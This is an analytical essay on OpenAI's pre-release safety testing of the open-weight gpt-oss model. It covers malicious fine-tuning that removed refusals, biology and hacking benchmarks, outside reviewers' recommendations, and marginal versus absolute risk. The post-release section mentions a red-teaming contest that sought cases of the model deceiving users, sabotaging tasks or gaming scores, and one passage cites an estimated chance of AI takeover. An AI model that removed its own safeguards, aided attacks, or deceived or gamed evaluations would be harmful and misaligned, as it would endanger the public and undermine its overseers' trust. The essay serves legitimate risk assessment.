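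For **ProtocolQA**, OpenAI used 108 questions about published protocols that contain a serious error, and required short written answers instead of multiple choice. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took the same test. The fine-tuned model scored 28.2%, below the median scientist's 42% and far below the 54% baseline. The exercises in finding mistakes had raised its score by only 2.6 points.

The size of this test limits what one can conclude from it. With n questions and a score of p, the usual margin of error is about

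1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ),

which comes to 8.5 percentage points here. The gap of 26 points between the model and the expert baseline is much too large to be chance. The model's lead of 4 points over R1-0528 could easily be, although comparing two models on identical questions is somewhat more precise than this formula suggests.

OpenAI built a test called **TroubleshootingBench** for gpt-oss. Scientists wrote down protocols they had used themselves that were not online, then described what would go wrong if someone did a step badly. The models and 12 experts with doctorates answered one question about each of 52 protocols. The fine-tuned gpt-oss got about 13 right on average, compared with 17 for o3, 19 for an expert at the 80th percentile and 10 for R1-0528. This was the only test on which gpt-oss was clearly better than the other open models, and it was better even before fine-tuning.

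OpenAI also tried to raise the scores by using more computing power on each question. It had several copies of the model answer independently and took the most common answer. This did not raise the score on the tacit-knowledge test, the only test for which the researchers reported results from this method.

### Where the paper and the model card disagree

Wallace and colleagues tested the near-final checkpoint, while OpenAI reported results for the release version in the model card. The two versions have similar abilities, but their scores do not match exactly. In the researchers' results, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, whereas o3 ranks first in the model card. A one-point difference is well within the noise on such a test, so the two models are best treated as tied.

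The two documents also describe the 54% baseline for ProtocolQA differently. It is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile in the paper, but a consensus of experts in the model card. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, because every model also scored below the median figure, which is lower than 54%.

The virology test in the model card has 350 questions with images, and all the models beat the average human score of 40% on it. The researchers used a newer version from the nonprofit SecureBio, but only the 101 questions that a text-only model can answer. Human experts had averaged 22% on the full newer version. The two human averages come from different sets of questions, so they don't contradict each other.

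### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI checked its own tests against four from SecureBio, which works on reducing the dangers of new biotechnology. SecureBio's tests covered troubleshooting in virology, working with particular dangerous pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, the last three are not public, which makes it less likely that the questions were in a model's training data.

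On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. As a stand-in for R1 with browsing, OpenAI used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1, to estimate what an open model could do with web access. R1 without browsing would have been a weaker baseline and made gpt-oss look like a bigger step forward.

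SecureBio went beyond question-and-answer tests by setting longer design problems, giving the model tasks to carry out as an agent, and probing it by hand. It found gpt-oss generally better than R1-0528 but less reliable and thorough than o3. This is slightly less favourable to gpt-oss than its tie with o3 on the four tests, and it shows that a model can match another's average score and still be less useful over a long piece of work.

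SecureBio finished its tests before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so it did not compare gpt-oss with either. OpenAI made those comparisons itself and found both models competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in the same week in July that Altman postponed the launch of gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss in June, as it originally planned, the main comparison would have been with R1-0528, and gpt-oss would have looked more clearly ahead.

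A model that scores high on such tests is not necessarily dangerous. On SecureBio's virology test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%, according to the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI still rated o3 below High. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* cautions that the test does not directly measure hazard, because it covers standard methods that researchers use every day. A model's advice on these methods would also help with harmful work, but a person would still have to understand it and carry it out.

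### Extra training in hacking

OpenAI trained the cyber version on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden piece of text called the "flag". Scoring is easy because the player either finds the flag or doesn't. The training set had 264 exercises, some at high-school level, some at college level and some without a difficulty rating. The model worked in an isolated computer environment with standard security tools and a web browser.

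The model could have used the browser to cheat, since people publish solutions to old competitions. OpenAI used o3 to search for websites with solutions, then blocked them. It also blocked pages that contained the flags and, in most cases, pages that named the exercise, and the researchers saw no cheating.

OpenAI kept a set of professional-level exercises out of the training and used them for the final test. An exercise counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, which OpenAI estimated from 16 attempts per exercise. This measure is lenient, which suits a worst-case test. Under the usual calculation, a model that succeeds only once in 16 attempts gets 75% of the credit for that exercise, because a random 12 of the 16 will include the successful attempt three times out of four.

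Even so, the extra training produced only a slight gain on the professional exercises, too small to distinguish from chance. According to OpenAI, the fine-tuned model came within three percentage points of o3. The researchers also tried training the model on successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, and having it propose several next steps and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four points or brought the model level with o3.

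A real attacker can simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need with the formula

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α describes how much fresh luck each new attempt brings. If every attempt were independent, α would be 1. In practice a model tends to fail in the same way again, so α is lower and repetition helps less. Suppose that p is 20%. With α at 1, seven attempts would be enough to solve 75% of the exercises. With α at 0.3, it would take about 440.

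From the actual results, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional exercises. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker who searches published code for flaws on a private machine, where failures go unnoticed. The number of attempts would be a much bigger obstacle to someone attacking a live system, because hundreds of failures are likely to attract attention. The exact number is unreliable because the estimate extends a curve far beyond the 16 attempts that OpenAI ran.

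The hardest tests were five simulated computer networks, and every model scored 0% on them without hints. To succeed, a model had to carry out a whole attack, for example by finding a weakness in a web server, using it to steal login details and then moving to another machine. OpenAI rated four of the networks easy and one medium, and all were simpler than a real company's network.

OpenAI ran 30 attempts on each network. If a model fails all 150 attempts, its average chance of success per attempt is very probably below 2%, assuming the attempts are independent. The result is therefore reliable for these networks and this setup. Wallace and colleagues wrote that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", but OpenAI stated in the model card that no model solved any network even with hints. The difference may come from the two versions of gpt-oss or from how OpenAI scored the attempts,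 but neither document explains it.

These results describe the models of mid-2025, and AI advanced quickly afterwards. That December, OpenAI warned that its coming models were likely to pose a "high" cyber risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on network attack exercises run by a different tester, Irregular, according to its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

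### Why training helped in biology and hardly at all in hacking

The fine-tuning removed the biology model's refusals, taught it to use a browser better and gave it added practice in biology. Wallace and colleagues tested versions with one, two or all three of these changes, so readers can see how much each contributed.

| Change in score, in percentage points | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added |
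|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | −1.0 | +8.4 | +0.3 |
| Long-form questions | +62.5 | +4.4 | +4.6 |
| ProtocolQA | −4.0 | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| TroubleshootingBench | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.1 |

By far the largest gain came from removing refusals on the long-form questions, and the next largest came from looking up obscure facts. The biology training never added more than five points. Most of what OpenAI measured was ability the model already had but refused to use, or information already on the web.

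Neither source of improvement helped much in hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also rarely helped. After the extra training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something that helped it make progress in only 4%. Biology questions often have answers in the literature, but a hacking exercise requires taking apart a particular program, and OpenAI had blocked the pages that explained how.

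The remaining approach was practice, but the model's main problems were general ones that also affected its work outside hacking. It misjudged how long its tools would take, gave up too soon on promising ideas, misused tools and overlooked hints. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks of this kind before the experiment, and 264 more exercises did little to correct these problems.

The biology figures are a concern for an open release because, if most of the improvement comes from removing refusals and connecting the model to a browser, an attacker does not need a million dollars or a specialist data set to get most of it. But the expensive part of OpenAI's experiment brought the smallest gains, so it is also less likely that someone with a somewhat larger budget, using the same approach, would get a far more dangerous model than OpenAI did.

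### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI drew one conclusion about absolute risk and another about marginal risk, and they rest on different comparisons.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues supplied evidence for this conclusion but wrote that their paper did not aim to settle the absolute level of risk, which also depends on how an attack might happen and what safeguards exist. They argued mainly from a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, so it should be below High as well.

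The argument had more room for error in hacking than in biology. OpenAI regarded all its released models, including o3, as well below High in cybersecurity, and a model that cannot break into a single practice network clearly lacks skills it would need to reach that level. In biology, OpenAI had started treating its newest system, ChatGPT Agent, as High a few weeks earlier. METR described o3 as close to the threshold because it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, missing it only on ProtocolQA. The argument therefore depended heavily on the model's poor performance at debugging protocols, and the outside reviewers questioned how OpenAI had set its thresholds.

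OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It assessed this marginal risk only in biology, where gpt-oss was most capable. In hacking, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3 and did not test other companies' open models.

As published and without a browser, gpt-oss scored about the same as at least one other open model on most tests. After malicious fine-tuning, it was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. The researchers therefore wrote that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

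The second comparison was unfair to gpt-oss in that OpenAI had fine-tuned it but not R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking. Attackers could fine-tune those models too, and removing their refusals and adding a browser would probably raise their scores. The true lead of gpt-oss was therefore probably smaller than the measured one. The main exception is TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss led before any fine-tuning.

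OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than in its earlier releases because it would have no effective way to intervene after publishing the weights. This reasoning makes more sense for rivals' models than for OpenAI's own, since a release that cannot be undone seems to call for more attention to absolute risk. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models either, so attackers will have those whatever OpenAI does. Wallace and colleagues still warned against relying on marginal risk alone, since a series of small increases in risk could reach the High or Critical level.

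*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* said in its 2025 version that the findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, concludes more modestly that the results led the researchers to believe the new harm from the release was limited. The earlier wording is more relevant to OpenAI's motives, and it presents the tests as one factor in the decision, possibly among others.

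### The limits the researchers acknowledged

Wallace and colleagues listed several ways a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they had. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. The hacking exercises, for instance, included plenty of cryptography but no newly discovered flaws in real software. They also gave the model only simple tools. Other researchers had got better hacking results by dividing a task among several copies of a model, with one handling the planning, or by adding specialised software.

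The researchers relied mostly on reinforcement learning, which is good at improving how a model reasons, but many dangerous capabilities depend more on knowledge. An attacker might achieve more by training the model at length on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The comparison with o4-mini suggests that this would bring no quick gain, but OpenAI did not try it on gpt-oss.

The comparison between models was also uncertain. The ranking changed from test to test, and some margins of error were several points wide, especially in hacking. The scores leave out qualities that matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune and how often it makes things up. OpenAI's model card reports that, without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 75% for o4-mini. A novice who cannot tell a correct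 instruction from an invented one would get less help from such a model than its best scores suggest.

Wallace and colleagues did not expect the results of such tests to stay reassuring. They wrote that if AI kept improving at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability. Developers would then need new ways to publish weights safely, such as making a model hard to fine-tune for certain tasks, and society would need better defences against biological and cyber attacks.

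## How well did the tests support the decision to release?

OpenAI's tests were good evidence that gpt-oss would add little to the danger from existing open models. They were weaker evidence that the model was safe in absolute terms, partly because OpenAI has not published the exact threshold it used. Outside experts reviewed and improved the method before the release. But METR, which made most of the recommendations, did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

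### What the reviewers changed

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied how AI agents exploit flaws in software. OpenAI gave them an early draft of its research paper, unpublished details of the training data and methods, and results from an earlier run of malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini. They also questioned the researchers for an hour. Together they made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI reported that it acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the urgent ones.

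Some of these changed the experiment itself. OpenAI added the exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, updated a virology test and built TroubleshootingBench. According to METR, an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested every model.

TroubleshootingBench mattered because o3, the model OpenAI used for comparison, had previously fallen short of experts only on ProtocolQA. The new test was a second one on which the models fell short of experts, so the case for low absolute risk in biology did not depend on a single test.

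OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. One was to use "best-of-N", which means keeping the best of several attempts by the model, on every test. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this in part and expected little more improvement from full reruns. That was a reasonable guess, since similar methods had helped little in hacking and not at all on the tacit-knowledge test. But OpenAI published no results from such methods for ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench, the two tests its biology conclusion relied on most.

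Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, answering that it measured something the other tests did not and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. A model can therefore still be rated below High partly because of a test that at least one reviewer considered a poor guide to the danger. Dropping the test would probably have made a High rating easier to reach.

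The third concerned attackers who combine models. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, and a strong closed model helps with eight but refuses two. An open model that can do only those two steps would look weak on average, but it would let the attacker finish the project. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to estimate how well open models could fill such gaps. OpenAI replied that the calculation would reveal little because closed models rarely refuse its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. This is true, but it means the tests can't detect this danger. Wallace and colleagues partly allowed for it by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals. That version gave an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from a closed model by splitting up requests.

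The published counts of recommendations are not quite consistent. METR says it made 17, six of them urgent. That would leave five recommendations from SecureBio and Kang, but six urgent ones, which is impossible. METR also says that OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI and METR may have grouped overlapping suggestions differently.

### What METR could not check

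OpenAI said the reviewers' job was to "independently review and validate" its method, but METR described a narrower job. According to METR, OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and was feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not attempt an overall assessment of the model's abilities. OpenAI can therefore cite METR's review to support much of its method, but not its decision to release the model.

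The time limit also restricted the kind of evidence the review could produce. Nearly three weeks is enough time to repair a benchmark or add training data, but not to recruit novices, give half of them the model and see who succeeds at real laboratory work. Such a trial would have come much closer to testing whether the model met OpenAI's definition of High capability.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval, as OpenAI's partners had done with their studies of GPT-2. METR states that its conclusions did not change, but that it made one material edit. In a passage about OpenAI's criteria for High capability, it had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed in ways relevant to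 the criteria, but not how.

The criteria were also METR's main remaining concern. It had asked OpenAI to state clearly what makes a model High, for example which expert baselines it must beat, and to justify the choice. OpenAI answered that it uses a "holistic process" that considers test results, possible attacks and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Preregistering a threshold means fixing it before seeing the results, so that nobody can change it afterwards. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

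Whether gpt-oss counted as High could depend on the criterion OpenAI used. The fine-tuned model beat experts on the long-form questions but fell short of them on both protocol tests. On tacit knowledge, it beat one expert baseline but not the other. It was clearly below High if a model must beat experts on every test, but it would have qualified if beating the lower baseline on half the tests were enough. OpenAI may have had good reasons for a strict rule, since answering written questions is far from making a weapon. But outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to the High level without knowing the criterion.

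METR suggested that OpenAI publish fixed thresholds, or at least share any updates with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that use them. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and this one only partly addressed.

### Rivals' models as a yardstick

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three rival open models in biology but fine-tuned only its own, which probably exaggerated its lead. This errs on the side of caution for marginal risk, because it overstates what gpt-oss added. The comparison is less reassuring about absolute risk. Nobody reported how close the rival models would come to the High threshold after the same fine-tuning, so even if gpt-oss added little, open models may already have been more dangerous than their published scores suggested.

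The result also depended on when rivals released their models. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the testing, and OpenAI wrote that these models were so capable that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

Competition therefore affected the test results as well as OpenAI's motive for releasing the model. Rivals' new releases lowered the marginal risk that OpenAI measured, but they did not make gpt-oss any safer. Under a marginal standard, a company whose model looks too far ahead can wait until a rival catches up. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed its launch for this purpose, but the delay had that effect.

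Benchmark scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that Kimi K2 has a trillion weights. Even at four bits per weight, it would take up about 500 gigabytes, roughly eight times as much as gpt-oss-120b. Someone who wants to work in secret on one machine would find gpt-oss far more practical. Mowshowitz was not sure that the difference mattered for malicious use.

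### How small steps add up

A series of releases can make open models dangerous even if each one adds little. Suppose experts could score a model's danger on a single scale, with serious danger beginning at 60. The best open model scores 50, and each new release adds 3. One company uses a marginal test, which allows any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best existing one. Another uses an absolute test, which rejects any model that scores 60 or above.

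| Release | Score | Increase | Marginal test | Absolute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 56 | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 59 | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 62 | 3 | Pass | Fail |

After n releases, the best open model scores

50 + 3n,

which passes 60 at the fourth release. The marginal test never objects, because it compares 3 with 5 every time and takes no account of the total.

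Wallace and colleagues gave this warning in their own paper, and Mowshowitz thought that gpt-oss illustrated it. In his view, OpenAI had released a better model because it was not *too much* better than what was already available, and "that process can then repeat". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same danger as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises undetected. It adds that AI companies do not share a baseline. One company may measure its model against a rival's latest release, and another against what people could do before language models existed.

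OpenAI addressed this by also applying an absolute test. The fine-tuned gpt-oss had to stay below High regardless of what DeepSeek or Moonshot had published, so in the example OpenAI would have held back the fourth model. Mowshowitz thought combining absolute and relative limits was the right rule for a company that insists on publishing weights, but only if a bad result would actually have stopped the release.

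An absolute test works only if its measurements are accurate enough. If OpenAI's tests scored models four points too low, the third model in the example would have a true score of 63 and would still pass. As models get closer to the line, smaller errors can change the result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) notes that on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, the best open and closed models were already within five points of the estimated expert level.

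The test also restrains only the company that uses it. If another developer publishes the model that scores 62, the danger is public even if OpenAI keeps its own model private. The marginal argument for publishing then becomes stronger, because OpenAI's model would add almost no further danger.

Later proposals have not fully solved this problem. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. This would save effort on the weaker models, but because closed models keep improving, an open model with the same dangerous abilities would receive less scrutiny each year. The framework also cautions that comparing a model with a baseline on release day does not establish how much harm the model could do later.

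### Better than other developers' tests

Critics of open releases still gave OpenAI credit for the tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had criticised its new Preparedness Framework, wrote that the company "did a lot right". In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Adler praised it for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and disclosing which recommendations it had rejected. But he recalled that OpenAI had once promised equally rigorous testing for all its frontier models, then failed to do it and withdrew the promise. David Manheim, who dislikes open releases of the most advanced models, thought OpenAI had acted as responsibly as possible but called this "a very low bar".

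A later survey by Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), supports the comparison with other developers. They knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. They examined the documents for widely downloaded models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. Six of the organisations described some filtering or curation of training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing how attackers could modify its model, and none reported training a model to resist such changes.

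Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have run tests without mentioning them, and that their survey did not judge the quality of anyone's work. The survey shows that OpenAI was unusually open about this risk, but not whether its tests were good enough. A company can be well ahead of its competitors and still underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

### Would a stronger attack have changed the result?

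Wallace and colleagues tried to find the "ceiling" on misuse of gpt-oss. But in the model card's section on hacking, OpenAI wrote that its results were probably lower bounds, because better tools or methods could raise the scores substantially. The second description is more accurate, because an experiment can show that a model is able to do something, but a failure may only mean that the researchers did not find the right method.

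Later research supports OpenAI's decision to disregard refusals when it estimated the worst case. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that safeguards failed in all of them under at least one form of tampering. This is evidence about whether a model will comply with harmful requests, but it doesn't show how much useful help the model can give.

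The research gives more reason for doubt about capability. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have no agreed way to choose which modifications to try when they estimate a worst case. Most have concentrated on fine-tuning, although people can also merge a model with others or alter it in other ways. In some cases, a little extra training or more time to reason has raised a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. OpenAI tested one kind of attacker, who relied mainly on reinforcement learning, and METR was not asked to consider richer attackers.

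OpenAI also did not try restoring the biology text it had filtered out. Other researchers have found that filtering can greatly reduce what a model knows about biological threats. If the filter had worked that well on gpt-oss, an attacker could have gained a lot by restoring the text, and OpenAI's test would have missed this. But the comparison with o4-mini suggests that little was missing, so the filter's apparent weakness makes the worst-case estimate somewhat more trustworthy. Casper and colleagues think the success of filtering may depend on details that developers rarely publish, such as how much text they removed.

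Filtering also protects less when a model can look things up. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant text. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with a browser, so the test covered at least part of this danger.

Stronger training methods would probably not have changed the finding on marginal risk. An attacker who found a better way to train gpt-oss could use much the same method on Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, so the models' scores would tend to rise together. The gap might widen if gpt-oss were unusually easy to improve, but OpenAI's biology training raised its scores by only a few points.

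The absolute finding in biology is less secure. To match the expert baselines, the fine-tuned model would have needed about 26 more points on ProtocolQA and 11 on TroubleshootingBench, but no single step in OpenAI's training had added more than about three on either. A somewhat better attack of the same kind would not have closed those gaps, though a different kind might have, and nobody has shown what the remaining gap meant for real danger. The gap was larger still in hacking, where every model failed on the simulated networks.

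The larger uncertainty is whether OpenAI was right to rate o3 below High, since its argument about gpt-oss depended on that rating. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) put the chance that a well-tested o3 would exceed such a threshold at perhaps 35%. He noted that o3 had outperformed expert virologists on the best public test and that no public test ruled out the concern. If OpenAI had misjudged o3, it could have misjudged gpt-oss for the same reason, however thoroughly it fine-tuned the model.

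### Expected deaths and the benefits of openness

Greenblatt also questioned whether crossing the line should stop a release. Two months before gpt-oss came out, he estimated that open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only closed models had this ability and their developers guarded them well.

The figure is an average over many years in which nothing happens and a few terrible ones. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people on Greenblatt's count. If open models raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that deadly by 0.1 percentage points, the expected toll would be

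0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year.

Greenblatt thought the increase would be somewhat more than 0.1 points. It would have to be about 0.33 points for deaths to reach 100,000, unless the pandemics were deadlier than COVID-19. He stressed that the estimate was very uncertain and depended heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. He still thought releasing such models was probably worthwhile, because it could reduce what he saw as a bigger danger, that future AI systems would escape human control. Researchers outside the AI companies can study and alter open models freely, and the public gets a better idea of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly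 30%, so even a small reduction was a large benefit in his calculation. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely could accept his other figures and reach the opposite conclusion.

Greenblatt did not want to campaign for such releases, which he described as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also wrote that the benefit would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. That would provide some of the advantages of open weights without giving terrorists the same access.

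According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with OpenAI's biology tests and thought that releasing gpt-oss made people safer on balance. He still saw about a 25% chance that the model would look High in hindsight. The two kinds of risk can be combined in one rough calculation. Let P be the chance that a model is above the line, D the yearly deaths if such models are freely available, and s the share of that harm that people could do anyway with other open models. The release then adds

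P × D × (1 − s)

expected deaths a year. With Greenblatt's 25% and 100,000, this comes to 25,000 if there are no substitutes, and 2,500 if s is 90%. Neither total is Greenblatt's own, and the values of s are invented, but they show why the comparison with Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking mattered so much. Without comparable rivals, a 25% chance of being wrong about the absolute level would have been far harder to accept.

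Mowshowitz called the release "a huge mistake", mainly because Chinese companies could train their own models on gpt-oss's visible reasoning and work out some of OpenAI's methods, a danger OpenAI had not tested. OpenAI's marginal test measured only what people could do with gpt-oss itself. If the release also helped other developers build stronger open models, its full effect on the risk would be larger than the test could measure.

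## What happened after gpt-oss was released?

Developers downloaded gpt-oss millions of times, but by autumn 2026 more than twenty Chinese open models were better. OpenAI followed it with a few specialised open models but appears not to have released a general-purpose successor by December 2026. Meanwhile, the company tightened the controls on its strongest models, which stayed closed.

### Refusals and the red-teaming contest

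Wallace and colleagues had trained away gpt-oss's refusals before its release, and OpenAI published that result on launch day. The company assumed that attackers would get a version that answered everything, and forecast that even this version would fall short of the High level. An altered copy that answers dangerous questions is therefore not evidence against the forecast unless it also makes a real attack much easier for a novice.

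On launch day OpenAI also opened a public contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model, as Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported. Entrants had three weeks to submit up to five flaws each, with instructions for reproducing them. Judges from OpenAI and other laboratories were to score how severe, widespread and new each flaw was.

Before release, OpenAI had used malicious fine-tuning to measure what an attacker could get out of the larger model. The contest was mostly about finding cases in which the model itself misbehaved, for example by deceiving its user, sabotaging a task or finding a shortcut to a high score without doing the work. Such faults can harm people who use the model in good faith.

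Anyone could enter without asking OpenAI for access to the model, whereas researchers had needed to ask for access to GPT-3. But the entries came too late to change the released weights. OpenAI could only use them to train later models and warn people who were running this one.

### Tracing harm to one model

As with GPT-2, a lack of known cases would be weak evidence that misuse is rare, because OpenAI cannot see what people do with gpt-oss on their own machines.

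A general rise in attacks using open models would not show how much gpt-oss contributed, because by the summer of 2026 attackers had stronger free models to choose from. Two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, came out that July and August.

Even a confirmed attack using gpt-oss would not by itself show that the model's release caused the attack. Suppose investigators found that 50 attacks had used gpt-oss, and that in 45 of them the attacker would otherwise have used Alibaba's Qwen with the same result. All 50 would count toward the absolute risk of gpt-oss, but only the five that its release caused would count toward its marginal risk.

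Events can tell even less about biology. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year implied that dangerous open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by about 0.33 percentage points. If gpt-oss had really been that dangerous, the chance of seeing no such extra pandemic in the sixteen months after its release would still have been

(1 − 0.0033)^(16/12) ≈ 99.6%.

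Sixteen quiet months are what anyone should have expected, whether OpenAI's tests were right or wrong.

OpenAI's narrower forecast, that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do, is easier to check. In October 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) counted more than twenty Chinese open models that were better than every Western open model except two American ones released that week. By then, an attacker had little reason to choose gpt-oss over other free models for its ability, though it was still unusually easy to run on modest hardware. This supports the forecast for 2026, but it is weaker evidence about the first months after the launch, when there were fewer substitutes.

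Mowshowitz had worried that Chinese companies would learn from the visible reasoning of gpt-oss to build stronger models. Outsiders have mostly seen American developers borrow from Chinese models instead. Hugging Face found that most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Some developers had fine-tuned the Chinese models, and others had compressed them or converted them for particular chips. But companies need not disclose that they trained a model on another model's output, so these figures don't rule out that Chinese companies learned from gpt-oss in the way Mowshowitz feared.

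### How many people used it

In April 2026, OpenAI's Hugging Face page showed the following figures. The download counts apparently cover the previous month, while the like counts cover the whole period since release.

| Model | Downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7,350,000 | 4,440 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,340,000 | 4,550 |
| Whisper large-v3 (speech recognition) | 5,840,000 | 5,460 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 50,400 | 90 |
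| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 42,900 | 196 |
| circuit-sparsity (a very small text model) | 712 | 203 |

These download counts are high. According to 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total. Models with more than 100 billion weights account for only about 1% of downloads of models whose size is known, which makes the figure for gpt-oss-120b more striking. Download counts don't measure the number of users, however, because a company's servers may fetch the same file many times and one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people.

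In August 2026, OpenAI itself used gpt-oss-120b to measure the speed of a chip it had designed, as described in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. An open model is suitable for comparing chips because other chip makers can run exactly the same file.

American open models still did not take the lead. By the spring of 2026, Chinese models had 41% of all downloads on Hugging Face, more than American ones, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released that August, received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, about three times as many as gpt-oss-120b had received in eight months. Developers had also built more than 170,000 variants of Qwen models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

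Figures on paid use show the same pattern. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models, so they may favour cheap open ones more than businesses in general do.

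The best Chinese models also came close to the best closed ones. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each solved 69% of the tasks, 凤凰网 reported. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model completes tasks using typed commands, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8, according to Mozilla. Closed models kept a clearer lead in professional knowledge work.

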